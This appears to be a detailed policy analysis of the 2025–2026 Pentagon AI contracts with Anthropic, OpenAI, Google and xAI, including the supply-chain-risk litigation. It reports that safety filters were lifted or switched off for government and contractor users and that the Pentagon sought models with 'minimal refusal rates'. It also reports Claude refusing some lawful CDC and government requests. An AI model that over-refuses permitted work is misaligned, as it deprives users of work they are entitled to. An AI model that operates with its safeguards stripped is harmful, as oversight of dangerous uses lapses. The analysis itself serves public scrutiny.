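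The argument against treating a clearance as equivalent to the filters is that the government clears a person before that person asks Claude anything. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory. The filters would catch a dangerous question from a trusted employee that a clearance would miss. Monitoring, which the policy mentions as one possible control, could make up for some of this. But Anthropic can't see Claude Gov's risk scores, so the equivalence depends on whether someone in the government reads them.

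The policy also did not specify how Anthropic would withdraw a model. Anthropic had promised to withdraw a model and substitute a weaker one if the company could not meet the ASL-3 standard even with temporary measures. It can do this itself for the public version, but on a classified network that it can't reach, it would have to ask the government or a contractor. The policy did not require Anthropic to secure their agreement in advance.

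Finally, the wording would allow the government body that receives the safety notice to be part of the department buying the model. The Pentagon has good reasons to want a safe product, but it also wants one that works quickly and rarely refuses.

The other companies' frameworks would lead to different results in the same case. OpenAI's would require safeguards before deployment, though the company could argue that military users pose less risk. Google's would clearly require an approved safety case for the public version, but it is less clear whether the military version would need one. xAI's draft imposed no firm duty in July 2025, and after August its tiered availability policy would have allowed it to give the Pentagon fuller access.

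### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, two days before it rejected the Pentagon's terms on permitted uses. The timing seems to be a coincidence, since Anthropic attributed the rewrite to competition among AI developers, not to its dispute with the government. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far. The old version set safeguards that Anthropic had to put in place at each level of AI capability. The new one separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

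Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect since 8 July, mentions government more directly. Anthropic expects the danger of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings to arise first inside AI companies, and perhaps later in systems "deployed within government". The policy also names weapons development as a field where AI that automates research could upset the balance of power. It still sets no separate rules for military customers and no threshold for hacking.

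For trusted users, Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which already include exemptions from the filters. It no longer has to show "equivalent levels of assurance", but it must describe and defend its safeguards in a risk report every three to six months. This rule is looser but gives the public more information, and the February report disclosed facts about a government model that had not come out under the old policy.

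It is unclear whether future reports must cover Claude Gov. When Anthropic introduced the new policy, it described the reports as covering "all our deployed models". The July text says "all publicly deployed models", plus internal models that pose much greater risks than earlier ones. Claude Gov is neither open to the public nor internal to Anthropic. Anthropic may use "publicly deployed" to mean any model it has released to customers, and it can include other models voluntarily. But if the phrase is read narrowly, the company could leave Claude Gov out of its next report without breaking the policy.

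Anthropic can also redact material because of national security restrictions or contracts with third parties. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and at least 200 employees see the complete report. Outside review is required only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate AI research, although a trust that oversees the company can request a review at any time. The reviewers may not publish national security information, so they could say publicly that they disagreed with Anthropic about a military model but perhaps not explain why.

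Google revised its framework in September 2025, adding a threshold for models that can manipulate people on a large scale and extending safety reviews to some large internal deployments. Neither change makes clear how the framework applies to a model version sold only to the Pentagon.

### Did the awards need to mention the frameworks?

A defender of the companies could say that they didn't need to tie the awards to their safety frameworks, because a framework is a general promise about a developer's models and still applies when the developer doesn't repeat it to each new customer. Anthropic's policy covered customers, provided for trusted users and required a review of major contracts. When Anthropic finally reported on Claude Gov, it treated the model as subject to the same framework as its parent model. OpenAI's framework is broad enough to support the same argument.

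The defense is weaker for Google, whose approval rule mentions general release. It fails for xAI because in July 2025 the company had not finished making the general promise that the defense relies on.

A critic could reply that a promise does little for the public if outsiders can't tell whether the company kept it. The contracts are heavily redacted, the custom models have no public safety reports, and Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to report on a limited deployment only to the government. Even the Claude Gov assessment came about eight months after Anthropic introduced the product line, and until then there was no published test of how the changes to its refusals had affected it.

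The critic's case goes too far when applied to Anthropic. The company disclosed that it had lifted the filters, gave its reasons and reported an awkward test result, so anyone can now argue with its reasoning. It has also published worse news. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 report revealed that the filters had been off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. Since Anthropic introduced the filters only in May 2025, those months must have included February 2026, when it published its first account of who was exempt. The reports do reveal problems, but sometimes late, and readers depend on Anthropic to find them first.

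The critic is mostly right about the other three companies. OpenAI may have tested its Mission Models against every threshold in its framework, and Google may have reviewed whatever it built for CDAO, but the public can't tell which companies did this work and which skipped it. Secrecy about military operations doesn't fully explain the lack of disclosure. Anthropic published how its model's refusals had changed without revealing what any analyst had asked it, and OpenAI could do the same for ChatGPT Mil.

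## Why did Anthropic's agreement break down?

Anthropic's work for the Pentagon ended over one contract term. From the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026, the government ordered agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two courts have since ruled on that declaration, one in favor of each side.

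### The terms before the dispute

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to a usage policy that Anthropic wrote for defense work and that always contained the two bans. By January 2026, according to the California court, this policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

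Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. If an analyst had used Claude to compile files on thousands of American protesters, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the press, and could then only have complained of a breach of contract.

The Pentagon accepted these terms for a long time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and awarded it the $200 million contract. It recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before 2 March 2026.

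### The demand for "any lawful use"

The demand first came up in talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic that to put Claude on the portal it would have to drop all its usage restrictions. The department, its contractors and their subcontractors would then be able to use Claude "for all lawful uses".

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this general policy. In his AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. News reports in January and February quoted him as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

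An "any lawful use" term replaces the supplier's list of forbidden uses with the law. For example, an intelligence unit might buy phone-location records from a data broker and want Claude to trace everyone who attended a demonstration. If this is legal, a supplier that has signed the term has no contractual ground to object. A contract that included Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance could still prohibit it.

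The talks soon went beyond the unclassified portal. In February, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's main negotiator, said the department would expand its use of commercial AI on classified networks as well. Claude was already running there through Palantir, so a refusal by Anthropic would cost the Pentagon a tool it relied on. (OpenAI signed its own terms for classified networks on 27 February.)

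Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. The California court described the private exchanges as respectful throughout.

### Why the Pentagon refused the two limits

The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things that Anthropic's terms ruled out, but it would not put both limits in writing. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

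The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not set the limits on how the military uses AI. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold "any veto power" over the department. Congress makes the law and voters choose the president, while Amodei answers to his company's board. If some legal use of AI in war is unwise, Congress can forbid it for every supplier at once. A military that accepts each company's own limits also has to keep track of several lists, which the companies may change.

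The Pentagon also worried about applying the limits in practice, because they are clear only in easy cases. A drone that finds and kills people by itself is clearly lethal autonomous warfare, but the phrase may or may not cover a ship's defenses that fire on an approaching aircraft faster than the crew can react, or software that ranks targets for an officer who approves each one in a few seconds. A commander who isn't sure whether a use is allowed has to ask the supplier or avoid using the system.

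Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer planning an operation could easily see it as a requirement to get a company's permission.

The worry became more concrete after an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The court did not name the operation, though Axios reported in February that the military had used Claude in its intervention in Venezuela. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael has not identified anything the company did to stop it. The incident is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a mission, but it does show that a supplier and a customer can be unsure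 what their contract allows while an operation is going on.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with the administration, makes this case most directly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor whose product is critical to a mission "reserv[ing] control over lawful military uses of its technology".

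### Why Anthropic insisted on them

Amodei wrote in his public statement of 26 February that the department, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He gave quite different reasons for the two limits.

The surveillance dispute was mainly about the law. Amodei told Michael that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". American law tightly restricts wiretaps and searches but is much looser about records the government can buy. In the past, people had some practical privacy even where the law gave them none, because nobody had the staff to read and connect millions of these records. A language model can read them at that scale. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

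Anthropic opposed the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it did not think the model was reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A limit set for this reason could be relaxed for a more reliable model.

An "any lawful use" term would also have put only a weak limit on autonomous weapons. The main restrictions on them are in the Pentagon's own policy, which a defense secretary can rewrite, so the Pentagon would largely have set its own limits.

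The two bans still let the military use Claude in many ways, including for some targeting. In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said that if Claude had been used in connection with the strike that killed schoolchildren in Iran, that use would not have violated Anthropic's limits.

Both of Anthropic's arguments have weaknesses. The Pentagon tests each Claude model itself before using it, so it could weigh Anthropic's warning about reliability and decide for itself. The surveillance argument depends more on a view of what the law should be than on technical knowledge, and Anthropic has no special standing to decide what the law should be. But a company does not need a decisive argument to decline a contract term. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the Pentagon was free to accept. Up to that point, both sides acted as parties to a failed negotiation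 normally do.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which contradicted the first threat's premise that Claude was too dangerous to use. Amodei refused on 26 February.

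At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. GSA dropped Claude from its civilian offers as a result. A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

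The law firm Goodwin soon advised contractors that no supply-chain risk statute allowed a ban that broad. The government's lawyers later conceded this in court.

The Pentagon completed the paperwork after the announcement. On 2 March, the next business day, Michael finished a four-page memo setting out the risk, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment, "I think we are very close here." Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

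Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. This was wrong, because Anthropic has no access to a model after delivering it. The government's lawyers dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery. Michael also cited the company's demand for restrictive terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

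Anthropic stood to lose far more than the $200 million agreement, of which the Pentagon is known to have committed only about 1%. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly because defense contractors and other customers would leave. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns.

### Did the Pentagon cancel the $200 million agreement?

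The public evidence conflicts on whether the Pentagon canceled Anthropic's contracts. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary from a database of civil rights cases, says that the Pentagon canceled them after giving notice of the designation. But in summary judgment proceedings in California, the government's lawyers argued that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The judge, Rita Lin, replied that this was only because she had blocked the government's measures in March.

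Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon started canceling the agreement in March and Lin's injunction interrupted the process. The procurement record was last updated in August 2025, so it doesn't show whether the agreement was canceled. The agreement probably stopped operating in the spring of 2026, but no public document gives a date for its formal end.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 applies only to the military and dates from a defense bill for 2011. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security across the government. A company must challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in the D.C. Circuit and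 one in the federal trial court in San Francisco.

| | Trial court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's post, section 3252 designation | Section 4713 exclusion |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | To get a contract term it considered essential |
| Chance to respond | Inadequate, because it came afterwards | Adequate |
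| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, 2–1 |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the split. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

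Section 4713 is broader because it covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's operation. A supplier could arguably do that without being hostile, by training a model to refuse lawful requests. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk.

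Both courts also considered free speech and fair process, and they reached opposite conclusions about the events of the same few weeks, so the statutes explain only part of the disagreement.

On speech, Lin concluded that the government would not have punished Anthropic if the company had refused the term quietly. Anthropic had held the same position for two years without losing the Pentagon's trust, and the threats began only after the dispute became public. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and the memo included complaints about its statements to the press. Lin also pointed to conduct that did not fit a real fear of sabotage, including Michael's email of 4 March and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its new model, Mythos. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the Pentagon's account that the refusal itself was the reason. In an April order,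 reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the same court had already described the refusal as the "impetus" for the determination.

Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, since nobody had shown that the matter was urgent. With a warning, Anthropic could quickly have corrected the mistake about remote access. The majority found that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion were enough. By then Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to reconsider and, according to Clearinghouse's docket, had received its decision by 4 June.

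Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. Section 3252 requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, and there was no sign that Hegseth had. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

A disagreement about how far judges should trust the Pentagon in wartime underlies these points. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. In September the majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Lin agreed that she owed the government deference on national security but still thought its reasons were too weak.

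The majority argues persuasively that courts should defer to the Pentagon when it chooses a supplier. A commander has good reason to avoid a model that may refuse an order halfway through a mission, and a judge can't easily measure that risk. It is less clear why the Pentagon needed a formal designation to act on it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes Lin's remark in March that the department "could just stop using Claude". The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of its subcontractors' work. Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that existing subcontractor rules seemed able to deal with it.

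In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which she evidently thought did not cover Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary to define key terms instead of on Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind.

The definition matters to other companies because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic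 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that companies will be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

The D.C. Circuit docket lists more than a dozen outside briefs supporting Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists only one supporting the Pentagon, which is Thayer's.

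### What is in force now

For the Pentagon and its contractors, little has changed since April 2026. Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 exclusion in place on 8 April. MeriTalk reported at the time that Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and that defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

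In August Lin permanently blocked the section 3252 designation and the ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, and barred the agencies from enforcing Trump's order. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713, which alone is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems. Lin's orders never required the Pentagon to buy Claude.

The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Palantir's Maven Smart System. The 180-day removal period had ended about a month earlier. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, may be an exception. It began deploying Mythos in about April, according to news reports that Lin cited, but it is not clear whether the agency still uses it.

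Anthropic's request for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case was pending on 20 November. Morse predicts that the full court will grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. A win would remove the exclusion, but the January strategy would still require "any lawful use" language in every new contract. To sell Claude to the Pentagon again, Anthropic would have to accept that language or persuade the Pentagon to make an exception.

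### What the case revealed about the 2025 agreement

The California ruling has only one sentence on the agreement, which gives its length, maximum value and general purpose of integrating AI across the department. Lin did not quote its terms. The usage policy she described applied to the companies whose platforms carried Claude, and Michael's memo likewise referred to the terms of Anthropic's contract with a prime contractor. The two limits may therefore never have been written into the $200 million agreement, and press accounts that present the dispute as a fight over that contract may be wrong about which document was at issue.

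The case also produced new information about testing, an issue that Heidy Khlaaf and Jack Shanahan had raised in 2025. Anthropic's head of public-sector work testified that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and the government did not dispute this. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. This is reassuring about Claude Gov, but the testimony does not show that anyone tested the prototypes built under the 2025 agreement in the same way.

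### Did Anthropic's safety framework matter?

Lin's 59-page ruling does not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, even where it describes Amodei's meeting with Hegseth, which took place on the day Anthropic published the new version. The omission is unsurprising because the policy has no threshold for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

A threshold of this kind might have helped Anthropic. It argued that Claude made too many mistakes to control weapons, and people can measure mistakes. If the framework had specified how reliable a model must be before it controls a weapon, and how to test it, the Pentagon could have run the test and disputed the result. Instead, the Pentagon had to take Amodei's word for when Claude would be ready, which made the limit look more like a veto.

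In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the government's lawyers repeatedly cited this as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The court record does not explain the refusals, but a disease agency asks many questions about dangerous pathogens, and the framework's filters against biological weapons may have blocked some of them. If so, the government used a safeguard required by the framework as evidence that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

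## What terms did OpenAI, Google and xAI accept in 2026?

OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose, the standard that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI also published limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions. As first signed, these limits seem to add little to what law and Pentagon policy already forbid, though wording on surveillance that OpenAI announced days later goes further. Google's terms are known only from anonymous sources and a company statement, and very little is known about xAI's.

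### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, had a million users within two months of opening in December 2025, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By September 2026, it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two-thirds of the people eligible to use it.

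In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complains that the Pentagon offers only usage figures as evidence of success. Her complaint is mostly accurate, though in May the department also claimed, without giving examples, that the portal had cut many tasks from months to days. Usage is a poor measure of usefulness because someone who rewords a failed request four times has submitted five prompts.

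OpenAI agreed to join the portal in February. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom chatbot for office work, such as summarizing policy and drafting purchasing documents, with safeguards "supporting all lawful uses". OpenAI therefore accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" phrase for unclassified work 18 days before it signed terms for classified networks. According to TechRadar, Google and xAI had already accepted the same clause.

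ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, went live on 31 August, about two months later than an OpenAI official had predicted in June. A former defense official explained part of the delay in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds a closed environment for each model. The National Security Agency (NSA) then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. A model could pass these security checks and still give a planner wrong answers.

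OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. OpenAI's reason was that ChatGPT needs a good connection and a lot of computing power. One of its officials suggested that logistics staff might use the tool to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. But the officials who ruled out combat would not be named, and an "all lawful uses" term would not stop the Pentagon from using the models for combat later.

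### Amendments and new agreements

The Intercept reports that the 2025 prototypes became the basis for AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. The legal form of only some of these steps is public.

| Date | Company | Use | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google | Gemini on GenAI.mil | Not public |
| About December 2025 | xAI | Grok on GenAI.mil | Not public |
| 6 February 2026 | OpenAI | More prototype work (P00003) | Amendment to the 2025 agreement |
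| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Not public, possibly P00003 |
| By 23 February 2026 | xAI | Grok on classified networks | Follow-up deal, form not public |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI | Models on classified networks | Amendment to the 2025 agreement |
| Late April 2026 | Google | Gemini on classified networks | Follow-up deal, form not public |
| 1 May 2026 (announced) | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | AI on classified networks | New, since none of them had a 2025 agreement |

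OpenAI announced ChatGPT's move to GenAI.mil three days after agreeing to amendment P00003, and described the move as building on its pilot with CDAO. The amendment may therefore cover GenAI.mil, but no published passage confirms this.

OpenAI's classified deployment was made through an amendment, so on paper it is still part of a prototype project. HigherGov's record, last changed a month later, still lists the agreement as "Open AI Frontier AI Prototype". The Pentagon would have had to decide whether the prototype had succeeded before making a follow-on production award, but it may not have had to do so before putting OpenAI's models on classified networks.

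### OpenAI's amendment of 27 February

OpenAI signed on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

Under the amendment, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help staff install and use its system. The Intercept quotes a passage that allows them to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region such as the Middle East. OpenAI's post defending the deal, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), mentions "forward-deployed" engineers with security clearances but not where they might be sent.

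The post also lists these engineers as a safeguard, along with safety researchers who hold clearances. The engineers' two roles are hard to combine, because an engineer sent to help a headquarters plan faster depends on the goodwill of the officers there and would have to report them if they misused the model. Still, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI would have staff on site.

OpenAI claims it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, partly by running and updating classifier filters. If the contract gives OpenAI this right, the details are probably in the fully redacted "System Oversight" section.

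#### The published limits

OpenAI listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system that scores citizens. It then quoted some of the contract's wording, which is narrower than these red lines.

| OpenAI's summary | Published contract wording | Does it go beyond law and policy? |
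|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Not "independently", where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Apparently not |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | None that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities" | Apparently not |
| No mass domestic surveillance (February) | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities" | Apparently not |
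| No mass domestic surveillance (March addition) | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Yes, in part |

Suppose the Pentagon wants an OpenAI model to direct drones that pick their own targets inside a marked area. Warren points out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main policy on them, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the department decides that approving the area in advance is appropriate, neither its policy nor OpenAI's clause requires a person to approve each target.

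The clause on automated decisions has the same structure. It stops a model from making a decision that some rule reserves for a person. If no such rule exists, the published wording leaves the Pentagon free to automate the decision, however serious.

Critics therefore have a strong case that, on weapons and automated decisions, OpenAI accepted the "any lawful" wording that Anthropic had objected to and restated the law next to it. This helps explain why the Pentagon could sign. It objected to Anthropic's terms mainly because a supplier would set the limits, and under these clauses Congress and the Pentagon set them.

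#### OpenAI's reply

In response to the charge that the government could change the rules, OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". On that reading, a later, looser policy would not change what the Pentagon may do with OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's published wording only partly supports the claim that the contract freezes the rules. The sentence about testing autonomous systems before deployment cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence requiring human control refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date. The contract may contain a general clause that freezes all the rules, but OpenAI has not published one. Even if the contract does freeze the 2023 directive, that directive lets the department judge what level of human control is appropriate.

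OpenAI also argues that its models could not power a fully autonomous weapon because they run only in the cloud. It says such a weapon would need "edge" deployment, meaning a model that runs on the drone or missile itself. Running only in the cloud is an obstacle for a weapon that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but less so for one with a good connection, because a model in a data center can send it instructions.

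OpenAI models are already part of a project roughly like this. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, they are to turn spoken commands into digital instructions for drone swarms, as part of a team led by Applied Intuition in a $100 million Pentagon contest. A person still gives the command, and OpenAI considers the work consistent with its usage policy. But the project shows that a model can help control a drone without being on board.

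The best part of OpenAI's reply is about its "safety stack" of model training, filters and monitoring. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack and will not supply models with "guardrails off". It says other developers loosened their models' safeguards and relied on usage policies. Anthropic did train Claude Gov to refuse less, and it could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor intervene. If OpenAI can block a request on a classified network, it has a kind of control that Anthropic lacked, even though Anthropic's written limits were stricter.

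The published excerpts don't settle which of the two promises prevails if they conflict. If an officer makes a lawful request and OpenAI's filter blocks it, the Pentagon can point to its right to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI can point to its discretion over the filter. The question matters in practice because the majority in the D.C. Circuit's September ruling counted restrictions built into Claude as support for treating Anthropic as a risk.

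OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. It would first have to discover the breach and show that the use violated law or policy, which the Pentagon's lawyers would presumably dispute.

#### The wording added in March

After the signing, critics objected that the deal could still allow mass surveillance of Americans. The February wording covered "private information", but it was unclear whether that included phone-location records that anyone can buy from a data broker.

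On 2 March OpenAI published two more clauses. The first bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second clarifies that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data that the government has bought.

This addresses the gap in the law that Amodei had raised with Michael. An analyst with purchased location records could not use OpenAI's model to trace everyone at a demonstration, even if a Pentagon lawyer had approved the project.

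The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for what intelligence agencies call incidental collection. For example, an analyst might search the same file for a suspected foreign agent and in the process learn the movements of thousands of Americans. Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements allow this. The clauses also protect only "U.S. persons", which in surveillance law generally means citizens, permanent residents and American organisations, so a foreign student on a visa would probably not be covered.

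OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This may be the most important limit on surveillance, since those agencies do much of the department's spying, but it does not appear in either clause OpenAI quoted.

It is also unclear whether the two sides signed the March wording. Axios reported on 3 March that they had agreed on it but not formally signed it. OpenAI's procurement record shows that the agreement had changed again by 31 March, with the extra dollar and the later end date. That change may have included the surveillance clauses, but no signed copy seems to have become public. In September an OpenAI spokesperson said the signed agreement reflected all three red lines, which would be true in some sense even if only the February version had been signed.

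### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI's promise not to remove its safeguards became harder to assess in September 2026, when The Intercept published part of a document, P00003, that the government had released in the outlet's lawsuit. The document requires OpenAI, among other deliverables, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

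On 6 February, OpenAI and the government signed a separate form recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version of P00003. The form may refer to a different text of P00003 from the one the government released, so the two documents suggest but do not prove that OpenAI agreed to supply a model that rarely refuses requests.

OpenAI says the signed version does not contain the refusal wording in the released paper. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the paper appears to be a draft that the Pentagon proposed before OpenAI commented on it. He said OpenAI rejected the wording, which it had "never agreed" to, and the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

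The government changed its account several times:

1. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed and executed contract.
2. Hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
3. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Michael, then contacted the outlet and suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought the paper might be a draft but wasn't sure. He promised a full explanation and later stopped replying.
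4. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the paper "was not the final version" and that the government would release the correct one, with no definite date.

Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss also said that the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. His denial is narrower than OpenAI's. The February 27 amendment had already replaced the earlier text, so his statement could be accurate even if the signed P00003 had contained the phrase for three weeks.

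There are good reasons to doubt the draft explanation. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. The mistake would also have happened more than once, because the outlet found the request for fewer refusals in two documents. On the other side, OpenAI's denial is flat and specific, and the government has promised to release a document that could expose it as false. A company that knew it had signed the wording would be taking a foolish risk. OpenAI's account is therefore more likely than not, but the corrected document would be much better evidence, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, which gives each side a reason to be wary of the other.)

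OpenAI itself attributes the wording to the Pentagon, so there is little dispute that the department wanted such a model. It is less clear what the Pentagon wanted the model to stop refusing. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant something milder. An ordinary chatbot may decline to discuss the range of an enemy missile, and an analyst who needs that information for work could reasonably object.

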